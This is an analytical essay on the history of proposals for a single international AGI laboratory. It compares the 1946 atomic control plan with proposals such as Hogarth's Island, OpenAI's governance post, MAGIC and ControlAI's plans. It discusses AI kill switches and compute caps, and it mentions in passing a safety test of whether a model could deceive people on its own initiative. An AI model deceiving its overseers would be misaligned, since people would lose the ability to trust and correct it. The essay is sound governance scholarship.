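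They proposed a special UN agency whose only purpose would be to develop AGI safely. Member states would supply the resources and invest equitably in creating the world's "first and only" AGI. All of them would ratify a Benevolent AGI Treaty, which would make any beneficial AGI a public good and prevent any one party from taking it over. The treaty would be based on the 23 principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. They modeled this cooperation on the International Space Station.

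Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's second proposal, meant for a world not ready to cooperate so closely, was a watchdog agency that would track public and corporate AGI programmes in every country. It would have legal authority to intercept unlawful attempts and to freeze or end them without asking anyone's permission. For this body, they recommended studying the history of the IAEA. On its own, the watchdog would be an inspectorate with unusually strong powers rather than a single developer, because programmes that followed the treaty could presumably continue.

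Neither proposal alone would quite create an exclusive developer. The joint project is meant to produce the only AGI, but Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy do not explicitly say that the treaty would make every other attempt illegal. They want safeguards against anyone copying the AGI without authorization under the treaty, and they recommend combining their solutions in layers. If the watchdog enforced the joint project's claim to be the only one, the two proposals together would create an exclusive developer.

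*Beyond MAD?* shares part of the 1946 design but never mentions the Baruch Plan or the Atomic Development Authority, although it refers to the Manhattan Project, the arms race and the IAEA. It has no equivalent of the 1946 plan's control of uranium, leasing of material or strategic balance, and it doesn't settle who would own the computers or where they would be. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy recognised that an AGI would be much easier to copy than earlier dangerous technologies, but left the problem to further research.

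They thought the joint project more likely than the watchdog, because it is easier to bring people together to build something than to tell everyone else what not to do. That may be true of starting a project, but keeping it the only one requires the watchdog too. They also gave weight to the researcher Seth Baum's argument that an outright ban can attract people to the work it forbids, which is a difficulty for an agency with the power to shut programmes down.

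The more people who can build AGI, the harder the watchdog's job would be. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy worried about individuals and small groups working outside any company or state. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) reached a more encouraging result in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, which models a race where every team pays for its own research but only the winner gets the prize. Only the most competitive teams enter, and because AGI is difficult, there are unlikely ever to be many. A treaty would be easier to enforce against a few large teams, but the model covers only teams competing for the prize, so it cannot rule out a group with other motives.

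Yampolskiy also co-wrote *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) with Duettmann, Afanasjeva and seven others. The white paper came out of a 2018 meeting and dealt with coordination between great powers. By then people who think about treaties had taken up AGI, but a detailed study of the atomic precedent did not appear until 2021.

### Zaidi and Dafoe return to the 1940s

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examined the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing new technologies, including AI. They relied mostly on historians' work, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and also used some original documents. Their evidence is much better for the United States than for the Soviet Union. They warned that the attempt to control the bomb is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. For that reason they focused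 less on the final failure than on how people formed their views and made decisions.

They chose atomic energy because its power was obvious from the start and great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race. But they also listed ways in which AI differs from it:

| | Atomic energy in the 1940s | AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe saw it in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | States, which also pay for it | Mainly private companies |
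| Secrecy | Heavily guarded, apart from the basic science | More public and international |
| Economic use | Uncertain, and confined to a few places | Already spread across the economy |
| Evidence of danger | Two destroyed cities | Subtler risks that depend more on theory |
| Checking on others | Comparatively easy, through tests and the supply of material | Harder |
| Military value | Levels off once a state can strike back after an attack | No obvious limit |

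Most of these differences make a single authority harder to create for AI than for atomic energy, but a few differences in the historical setting make it easier. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less sharply.

Plans that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is disruptive enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. The main example is the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which asked states to accept more intrusion than the new UN Charter did, yet became the basis for the American government's official proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to fear of the bomb, the recent war, the wave of new international institutions and the support of the atomic scientists. This gives advocates of an AI authority some encouragement,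 but two of those four conditions came from a world war.

People's views also changed quickly. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told President Roosevelt not to give the Soviet Union atomic information without something in return, such as a more liberal Soviet government. By September 1945 he had dropped that demand and wanted a covenant under which the Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development while the West shared the peaceful uses and promised not to use the bomb. He made his case to the cabinet just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that reformers should look for officials who are about to leave office.

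Some influential supporters of international control of atomic energy cared mainly about American power. Negotiations were popular, and if they failed, the United States could blame the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, set up the committee that produced the Acheson–Lilienthal report partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic policy. Baruch and his team regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. These supporters helped produce a proposal but quickly dropped it once the talks stalled. A government may therefore endorse an international AI project without intending to join one on terms that others could accept.

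General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled much of the information about the bomb and used that control to win arguments. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the secrecy rules kept them from challenging him effectively. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

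Groves's confidence rested partly on raw materials. In December 1945 he claimed that a trust through which the United States and its allies bought ore controlled 97% of the world's uranium output. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb less than four years later, so controlling nearly all known production had not been enough to prevent it. The Authority, however, would also have had the right to prospect inside the Soviet Union.

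Secrecy also misled the American military. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. This also weakens Bostrom's example, since a country with seven bombs probably could not yet have dominated the world.

Pressure at home led President Truman to commit himself to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had sought anything from Moscow in return. But the public's views were not very consistent. In surveys that September, about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long. In October, 67% supported an agreement among countries never to use the bomb, but only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, which might have enforced such an agreement.

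Opinion was also easy to manipulate. In February 1946, leaked news of Soviet atomic spies reduced support for international control and strengthened the case for military control at home. Groves may have leaked it, though historians also suspect the FBI.

Scientists were among the first to warn of an arms race, and Oppenheimer largely drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report because nobody else on the project knew enough physics. This dependence on him hurt the plan, which relied on denaturing, a technique that never worked as hoped. Scientists also lost influence once the decisions moved to the White House. They were unhappy when Truman appointed Baruch but could not respond effectively. The diplomat George Kennan called the politically active scientists "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe advise today's experts to spend time finding political allies, even if their research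 suffers somewhat.

### Advice for reformers, but no AI authority

Zaidi and Dafoe describe the 1946 Authority in some detail but do not recommend an equivalent for AI. Neither their abstract nor their nine lessons contain a proposal for an international AI laboratory, a treaty against private development or a limit on computing power. They advise those pursuing international control to build a broad coalition, campaign in public, give technical experts a central role and be careful about extending secrecy. They are sympathetic to radical cooperation when a technology threatens human survival, but conclude that a workable scheme is hard to agree on and that a state that tries to cooperate may lose technological or strategic ground.

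Zaidi and Dafoe also explain the failure in 1946 differently from Dialogue Review's account of Bostrom. If Stalin refused mainly because other countries could outvote him, the remedy for AI might be a better voting rule. They thought the plan had so many causes of failure that removing one would not have saved it. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. The staged handover also gave Washington what they call a "hidden U.S. veto", because it could have walked away after the survey of Soviet resources. A country that led in AI could keep the same advantage under any plan that made the others open their data centres first, however fairly the votes were shared.

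## Early 2023: first calls for an exclusive laboratory

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, the test for new American lawyers, while the earlier GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Investment had also grown. In 2012, DeepMind, the only start-up trying to build AGI, had received $23 million. By the spring of 2023, at least eight organisations were raising $20 billion between them. Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, gave these figures in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay for the Financial Times.

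In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Hogarth, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, though some signatures turned out to be fake. A research institute founded by Timnit Gebru replied that companies were using "hype" about existentially dangerous AI to attract capital. A pause would have left the same companies free to resume competing when it ended, while other proposals that spring would have changed who built such systems.

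### Hogarth's Island

Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He thought the people racing to build it understood the danger, and many of them admitted to him in private that they had no way to slow down together. They were also spending little on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. While researching a 2021 report, he had found fewer than 100 people working on alignment across the main AGI laboratories. They made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind, 7% at OpenAI and 42% at Anthropic, in which he held a small stake. He thought even Anthropic was caught in the race.

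Hogarth suggested putting narrowly useful AI systems through trials, as new drugs are, and regulating attempts at AGI like gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Governments have at times halted such research after accidents. He then described a thought experiment called "The Island", in which experts would try to build God-like AI inside a facility with the best security people can devise and no connection to outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and nobody could sell the result "off-island" until it was provably safe.

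The Island is an outline of an exclusive developer. In 2018, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy wanted the world to build a single AGI, but unlike Hogarth, they did not explicitly say that the law would forbid other attempts. At the end of the essay, Hogarth went a little beyond the thought experiment and supported "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation". He urged the leading laboratories to merge their efforts and reminded OpenAI of its charter's stated willingness to "merge and assist".

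CERN is a precedent for only part of Hogarth's design. It shows that governments can run expensive research together for almost 70 years without a profit motive. But no treaty stops anyone else from building a particle accelerator, and CERN publishes its results. The Atomic Development Authority would have been a closer precedent for the ban. Hogarth does not mention it, although he writes about Oppenheimer and the first atomic test.

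He brought up the test because physicists had worked out beforehand that the explosion would almost certainly not ignite the atmosphere. He argued that nobody could do a similar calculation for a large language model, because nobody understood such models well enough. This makes his condition for leaving the Island very hard to meet. If researchers cannot predict what a system will do, they cannot prove it safe, and the Island might have to keep its product indefinitely. Someone who fears extinction may accept that, but the states paying for the facility might not, and the longer it produced nothing they could use, the more tempting a secret project would become.

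Hogarth did not say who would own the Island, which country would host it or how its members would vote. His one practical idea for enforcement was to regulate access to advanced chips. The major laboratories were waiting for new hardware, and he expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the computation of the largest existing ones. He therefore thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control. He also thought American and allied chip sanctions made China unlikely to overtake DeepMind or OpenAI. If he was right, Western governments could have begun without China, but they would still have needed its agreement, or lasting control over its chip supply, to make the ban worldwide.

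The essay was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's website, according to the person who copied it to the online forum LessWrong. Hogarth expected the race to continue until a catastrophe alarmed the public and governments.

### An open laboratory with the same model

Two weeks before the essay, a German association called LAION had also asked for a CERN for AI, but it wanted to give the most advanced models away. LAION was best known for a dataset used to train image generators, according to Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023). LAION's *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) called on the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to pay for an international supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip performed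 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption, the centre could repeat the training of GPT-4, at Belfield's figure of 2×10²⁵ FLOP, in a little over two days. Real training is less efficient, but the centre would still have been a frontier laboratory.

Everything about the centre's models would be open. Researchers could study the training data, and small companies could adapt the models to their own needs and keep control of the weights. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted to free universities, governments and countries from dependence on a few corporations. *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), the version of the text on openPetition, named Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. LAION did not propose to close them down, so its centre would have been a pooled laboratory rather than an exclusive one.

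LAION opposed the pause, arguing that slowing down would let companies and states make advances in secret while public researchers lost the ability to examine them. The same objection applies to Hogarth's ban, since a project hidden to evade a ban is at least as hard to examine as one hidden to evade a pause.

Both proposals borrow from biology. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous microbes, where experts would do the riskiest work. They wanted the findings published, whereas Hogarth wanted the system itself locked up until somebody had proved it safe. A single laboratory could not follow both policies for the same model, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Openness would help outsiders find a flaw, but the developers could correct it only in the next version, and anyone who preferred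 the flawed version could keep it.

The petition collected 3,627 signatures in three months. LAION then asked the European Parliament, in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023), not to let the coming AI Act stifle open development.

### OpenAI's single project

On 22 May three of OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, raised the possibility of a joint government project in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They said that the leading developers would need some coordination and gave two examples of how to arrange it. Major governments could set up "a project that many current efforts become part of", or everyone could agree to limit annual growth in the capability of the best systems.

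The first option is only half a sentence long. It covers "many" efforts, not all, and the three did not say what would happen to a company that stayed out, who would own the chips and weights, or whether joining would be voluntary. On its own, it is closer to a pooled laboratory than to Hogarth's Island. For the second option, they did not suggest how to measure a year's growth in capability.

They gave much more detail about an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* notes that OpenAI had already called for such an agency at a US Senate hearing. Above a threshold of capability or computing power, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company deployed its system. Inspectors could find large projects partly by tracking computing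 power and electricity use. Companies could adopt some of these rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would need no licence. The proposal assumes that several developers would still be working above the threshold, so the three evidently did not expect one project to absorb them all.

OpenAI's reason for not simply stopping work on superintelligence also weakens the case for an exclusive developer. The company argued that the benefits were enormous, that the cost of building superintelligence fell each year and that more and more groups were trying. Stopping them all would take something like global surveillance, and even that might fail. A ban on every project except one would face much the same problem, since it would still have to stop nearly all of them. The 1946 consultants' partial answer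 was that states would accept a prohibition more easily if an international agency developed the technology and shared its benefits. This may help with governments, but it would do less to stop a company or small group that wants the technology for itself. OpenAI was also an interested party, since it hoped to build superintelligence and a halt would have ended that work.

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer doubted that any form of global control would work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argued that no great power would give up AI while its adversaries might be developing it. He quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution on how AI differs from nuclear weapons: uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless lawful uses. Thierer also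 feared that heavy-handed enforcement could cause conflict between countries, and noted that one advocate of a halt had already suggested airstrikes on data centres.

On computing power, he cites a 2016 article for the claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware, which is true of much research but not of training a model like GPT-4. His point about great powers is harder to answer. Hogarth and OpenAI both relied on governments agreeing to restrain themselves, and neither explained why a government that expected to win the race would do so.

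### Four institutions instead of one

In July, Ho and ten colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published a more systematic study. They listed eight jobs that an international body might do for AI and divided them among four possible institutions.

| Institution | Its job | Bodies it would resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about the opportunities and dangers | The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC |
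| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | The IAEA and the UN's civil aviation agency |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or build advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries |
| AI Safety Project | Research how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | CERN and the fusion project ITER |

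The Commission would give governments a shared account of the risks before any disaster had happened. Its main problem would be the scarcity of research on the dangers of advanced AI, whereas the climate panel's latest assessment drew on about 14,000 scientific papers. Governments might also press the experts for conclusions that suited them. A wide membership would make the Commission more legitimate but could make agreement harder. Ho and colleagues considered it worthwhile in most circumstances, though they thought that smaller and less formal panels might be needed to keep up with the field.

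The Governance Organization would need some way to make states take part. Countries already refuse flights from places the aviation agency has not certified, and they could do the same with AI imports. But international standards take a long time to negotiate, and a model at the frontier one year may be widely available the next. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million four years later, and a rule written for a handful of companies would have to cover many more. They thought states might then consider controlling chips, data or the models themselves, but warned that this would also obstruct ordinary uses.

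The Collaborative had two possible purposes. One was to help countries that commercial developers serve badly, for example because a model works poorly in the local language or costs too much. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help much where education and infrastructure were lacking. The other, more speculative purpose was political. A neutral coalition with advanced AI could make states less afraid of falling behind, and could offer membership as a reward for accepting stricter rules. It could also use its systems to fix weaknesses in software that power grids and hospitals depend on. But a system good enough at finding those weaknesses could also be used to exploit them, so the Collaborative might spread the danger it was meant to reduce.

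The Safety Project could also do harm by drawing safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. Ho and colleagues suggested that some people hold posts at both. They also thought the project might need less secret material than it seemed to. Outside researchers can test a model for dangerous abilities through an ordinary online connection. Those who study a model's internal workings need its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

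### The footnote on the Atomic Development Authority

Ho and colleagues offer the 1946 Authority as a precedent for only one of the four institutions, the Frontier AI Collaborative. A footnote lists the Authority among organisations that "hold dangerous technologies", and the main text cites Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the Baruch Plan. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, which probably explains why the Authority is mentioned.

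Ho and colleagues never discuss a monopoly on AI development or compare the Authority with one. Their Collaborative might hire existing companies or pay for access to their models, whereas MAGIC, proposed that October, would forbid those companies to build the most advanced models.

The division into four institutions also separates powers that the consultants of 1946 had deliberately combined. The Collaborative would build advanced AI, while the Governance Organization would check compliance and control inputs such as chips. The Atomic Development Authority would have held all the equivalent powers over atomic energy. Ho and colleagues discuss merging some of their institutions, such as the Commission and the Safety Project, but not the Collaborative and the Governance Organization.

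They treat the spring's proposals in much the same way. They cite Hogarth's essay among proposals for joint development or wider access, but do not mention that his Island proposal would have outlawed everyone else's work. They cite OpenAI's post in support of the Governance Organization, but do not discuss the post's suggestion of a single government project.

The Authority resembles the Collaborative in one respect, since it would have leased reactor fuel to states that could not lawfully make their own. But the consultants hoped to denature the fuel first, and Ho and colleagues had no equivalent safeguard for a general-purpose model. They suggested keeping the weights under tight security and excluding states likely to use the technology for war.

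## MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium of 2023

Hogarth had described an exclusive developer as a thought experiment. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one as an institution that governments could set up, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Hausenloy was at a school in Singapore, Miotti at the AI company Conjecture, and Dennis at Princeton University. Miotti promoted the idea in several other texts that autumn, but by 2026 he was asking for something different.

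Hausenloy and colleagues objected to proposals that would test an AI system only after a company had trained it. They thought a powerful system might improve rapidly during training, so somebody had to supervise the training and be able to abort it. They concluded that one central facility should do all such work and that the law should forbid it everywhere else. This doesn't quite follow, because a government could also post inspectors in each company's data centre with the power to stop a run. Later in the paper, they make a better argument for a monopoly, which is that safe designs will probably be weaker than unsafe ones and will lose to them wherever the two compete.

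### A ban with one exemption

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two limits on training compute. If a run reached the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", the country where it took place would monitor it closely, require strict reporting and audit it regularly. A run that reached the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal unless MAGIC carried it out. They proposed starting the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP and gave no figure for the lower limit. GPT-4 had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have stopped companies from training new models with as much compute as GPT-4 or more.

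Member countries would first order cloud-computing providers, which rent out chips, to refuse any run above the limit. A company renting 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would, at full speed, reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than twelve days. The provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, so it could cut the customer off in time. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore thought countries would need no new monitoring at home. But a company could do half the run with one provider and half with another, and neither would notice a violation unless somebody compared their records. A company like Google, which trains models in its own data centres, would have to police itself. The paper makes member countries responsible for verifying one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting hardware or testing finished models.

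Over the longer term, members would also have to control advanced AI chips. In 2023 most businesses worldwide could buy them, and nobody tracked where they went. The researcher Lennart Heim, whom Hausenloy and colleagues quote, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. That number would grow as chips became cheaper. Members would therefore keep a directory of chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs and the machines that make them to any country that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

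Hausenloy and colleagues chose computing power because it is physical and easy to detect, and because every method of building AI needs it. They admitted that it might become a poor guide to what a model can do as developers learn to build strong models with less of it. They proposed lowering the threshold over time and having an agency monitor whether developers used the best safety methods. But each reduction would bring more companies under the ban, making it harder to let most AI development carry on as before, as they had promised.

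### What MAGIC would build

MAGIC would build advanced AI as safely as possible, however long that took. Its researchers would start by experimenting with models about as strong as GPT-4. Nobody understood how such models worked internally, and people discovered some of their abilities only after millions had used them. MAGIC would look for designs that were just as capable but whose workings people could understand and whose limits they could predict. Once the researchers had proved such a system safe, they would slowly make it more capable. If they couldn't prove it safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

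Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that safer designs carry a "safety tax", since progress might be slow and customers would prefer a system with more computing power and a direct internet connection. They also had little evidence that safer designs would work. They answered that such designs seem possible in theory and would not have to compete if rival work were banned. One candidate was Cognitive Emulation, Conjecture's own research programme, which tried to make a system predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. Another would separate a system's model of the world from the parts that plan and act. They added that humans are themselves human-level systems, and that their existence does not automatically lead to extinction. This comparison is weak support for a plan that depends on proof, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can make thousands of copies of an AI model,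 while people cannot copy themselves.

The safety research could itself be dangerous. For example, MAGIC might find a way to get the same ability out of a much smaller opaque model. If the method leaked, somebody could use it to make the largest existing models far stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Governments would then pay for some work whose results they could not see.

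The paper also describes a more gradual start, in which MAGIC could first build narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and then turn to general-purpose AI. The two sequences could run side by side, but Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how MAGIC would divide its staff and chips between them. The division would matter to members because the narrow systems would give them some results for their money while they waited for a proof that might never come.

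### One isolated site

Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be among the most secure places on Earth. Its sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and each group would know only its own part of the work. They would sign secrecy agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and promise not to do similar work after they left. The work would already be illegal in countries that joined the treaty, so the promise would matter mainly in countries that had not joined, and they would have little reason to enforce it.

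The facility would need a neutral and secure location. The paper suggests a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. A small host would be unlikely to use the machines to dominate others, but it could do little to stop a great power from taking them. The consultants of 1946 wanted to spread their plants across many countries so that seizing one would not be decisive.

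Centralisation would probably also slow safety research, as Hausenloy and colleagues admitted, because several groups with different approaches would make faster progress than one. They suggested that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction, although this would make security and control harder. They also pointed out that researchers could work remotely instead of all moving to one place. Remote work is difficult to combine with computers that have no connection to the outside world, because MAGIC would have to either bring its scientists to the machines or open a channel that a thief could also use.

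A looser version of the proposal includes a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that outside researchers could use remotely while MAGIC monitored their use. Safety researchers elsewhere could keep working on basic problems, such as how to interpret a model's internal workings.

### Members and benefits

The United States and China might lead the effort with a first group of supporters, but MAGIC would have to promise early on that every country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues thought smaller states would want to join because they had almost no influence over AI companies and might suffer the worst damage from dangerous AI. Membership would give them a say in the project and a share of its results.

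MAGIC's first results would be scientific. Once MAGIC had checked that a new cancer treatment was safe to release, sharing it with another country would cost almost nothing. Money would be harder to divide. If MAGIC later built general-purpose systems that could do much of the work people do now, the countries that deployed them might make enormous profits. The paper calls for equitable distribution but contains no formula for it, no voting rule for MAGIC's members, and no account of who would pay for the facility.

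Wide membership conflicts with security, since every additional government is another possible source of leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed admitting as many countries as possible to the moratorium but only a few selected people to the most advanced research. Selection would consider expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, where possible, nationality. They expected countries left out of the research to join anyway for the economic benefits and greater safety. That may be true of a country with no AI industry, but a government with a strong one would be giving up its own programme and would probably want its scientists to take part in the research.

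Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside the largest question about MAGIC, which is whether such a government would ever agree. They did not examine the moratorium's political feasibility or the laws it would need. They only suggested a possible beginning, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI work impose national moratoria and then build a treaty on them.

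### The precedents

Hausenloy and colleagues claimed that MAGIC has precedents, and they named five main ones. Each supports part of the design.

| Precedent | What the paper takes from it | Where it differs from MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Scientists gather around machines that only one laboratory has | Anyone may lawfully build a similar machine |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France | No single nation could replicate it | Its cost and complexity protect it, with no ban on rivals |
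| The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Countries agreed to give up a dangerous technology | Industry had a safer substitute |
| The Manhattan Project | About 130,000 people worked on it while the military kept its nature secret | One country ran it, to build a weapon |
| TRIPS, a trade agreement on intellectual property | Poorer countries could obtain and make medicines developed elsewhere | It mainly obliges countries to protect patents |

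The Montreal Protocol is the closest match for the moratorium, but it worked partly because manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. MAGIC is supposed to invent the safe substitute for today's AI. The Manhattan Project is a poor example of secrecy. It hid its purpose from the public, but the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, had spies inside it.

None of the five gave an international body the sole right to develop a dangerous technology. The Atomic Development Authority would have had that right, but the MAGIC paper mentions neither the Acheson–Lilienthal report nor the Baruch Plan. Hausenloy and colleagues may have come across the Authority, since they cited the study by Ho and colleagues, which lists it in a footnote. A plan that governments rejected would not have helped them argue that such arrangements are possible.

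### The TIME article

Miotti had already presented the idea to a wider audience in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, which TIME published some weeks before the paper came out. The article was online by 23 September 2023, when Peter (2023) linked to it on a discussion forum. The M stood for "Multilateral" in this version, but the design was the same: a single facility for high-risk AI research, a law against AGI development anywhere else, and a worldwide limit on computing power. MAGIC would share its discoveries only after they had been shown to be safe. Miotti hoped the United States and Britain would launch it after the AI summit Britain was to host in November.

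The article is largely about nuclear history but does not name the 1946 plan. Miotti begins with the first atomic test and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, then goes straight to CERN, which he dates to 1952, and the IAEA. He credits these institutions, among others, with helping humanity survive the following 70 years.

Miotti compares the limit on computing power with the way the world "already" deals with uranium. The comparison fits the rejected 1946 plan better than it fits current rules. States and companies now own, mine and enrich uranium, and the IAEA checks what they do with it, whereas the Authority would have taken it away from them. He also points out that nobody lets private companies develop nuclear weapons. But several governments have them, so the nuclear order is a precedent for taking AGI away from companies but not from states.

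### MAGIC as regulator

*Taking control*, which Miotti wrote for the November summit, gives MAGIC much more power. In the original paper, countries would enforce the moratorium and check on one another. In *Taking control*, MAGIC would set and revise the compute limits and approve the national regulators who supervised companies working below the banned level. It would also help stop others from developing advanced AI illegally. MAGIC would therefore do the dangerous work and police everyone else, as the Authority would have done. It would also decide how large its lawful competitors could grow, a conflict of interest that Miotti does not discuss.

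Miotti defends 10²⁴ FLOP as a starting point by noting that GPT-4 already did better than most people on difficult exams, that leading developers expected human-level AI within a few years, and that most AI projects used far less computation. These are reasons to choose a low threshold, but none of them leads to that particular number. He also gets the risks of a bad choice backwards, writing that too low a threshold would let others build AGI and too high a threshold would delay safe work.

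MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", most of which would be an arrangement between people rather than a device. Officials would watch for signs of danger, such as a model that could design biological weapons. They would have a direct line to developers and data centre owners, and could tell them to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills. In one, they would imagine that users had found a way to make ChatGPT carry out serious cyberattacks, and OpenAI would take the service offline for a few minutes. Such a drill would show whether officials could reach the right people, but would reveal less about whether a company would obey quickly in a real emergency, when obeying might cost it a lot of money.

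Companies working just below the ban would have to show that their systems were safe before building them. Miotti contrasted this with the "responsible scaling" policies that some AI companies had begun to adopt, which let a company keep building until tests find a dangerous ability. He objected that those policies were voluntary, that the companies judged their own compliance, and that nobody had a complete list of the abilities to test for. He cited the US nuclear regulator as a better model because it caps the extra cancer risk from a reactor at 0.1%. An AI company might have to show, for instance, that its model could not deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

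Miotti admitted that experts did not yet know how to produce such evidence. If regulators had applied his standard strictly, they would have had to refuse every application, and the ban would in effect have covered the middle category too.

Under his timetable, one major country would adopt a national limit, governments would meet six months after the summit to consider a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would have signed it within a year, by November 2024.

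Miotti also cited opinion polls as evidence of public support. In a British survey that his organisation, ControlAI, commissioned, 78% of respondents favoured a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. But a watchdog would inspect AI development, and none of the poll results he lists is about giving one laboratory a monopoly.

### A treaty without a laboratory

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (late 2023), Miotti also drafted the treaty that the plan needed. The draft borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another recent proposal for an AI treaty. It keeps the two limits but changes who may work above the higher one.

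| | MAGIC paper | *Taking control* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | No figure | No figure | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Between the limits | National monitoring, reporting and audits | Developers must first prove safety to a regulator | States require safeguards, such as outside audits |
| Higher limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Above it | MAGIC only | MAGIC only | Nobody |

The lower limit is very strict. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2, which could do little more than continue a piece of text, used twice that much computation. The higher limit applies to possessing and using a system as well as developing it, so OpenAI would apparently have had to withdraw GPT-4.

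The treaty only commits governments to negotiate in good faith over an international agency and does not itself create MAGIC. The agency's main job would be to verify that members kept the treaty, and it would also study how to control very powerful AI. If it found compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, the moratorium "may be lifted". The draft does not make clear whether the moratorium would be lifted for everyone, which could restart the race, or only for the agency, which would then become an exclusive developer.

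Enforcement is weaker than in Baruch's version of the atomic plan. Members would report the location of their large stocks of advanced chips and negotiate over access for independent investigators. If a government suspected someone of building highly dangerous AI, it would report this to the UN Security Council, where the veto would still apply. The draft sets no penalties in advance. It would come into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, and any member could leave with six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. These terms make the treaty easier to join, but they would also let a country leave with its chips and whatever it had learned.

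### *A Narrow Path*

In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan for surviving the development of superintelligence. In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and create institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a secret project from destroying the ban. Phase 2 would then focus on the science needed to build very powerful AI that humans can control, including ways to measure intelligence and to engineer systems that are safe by design.

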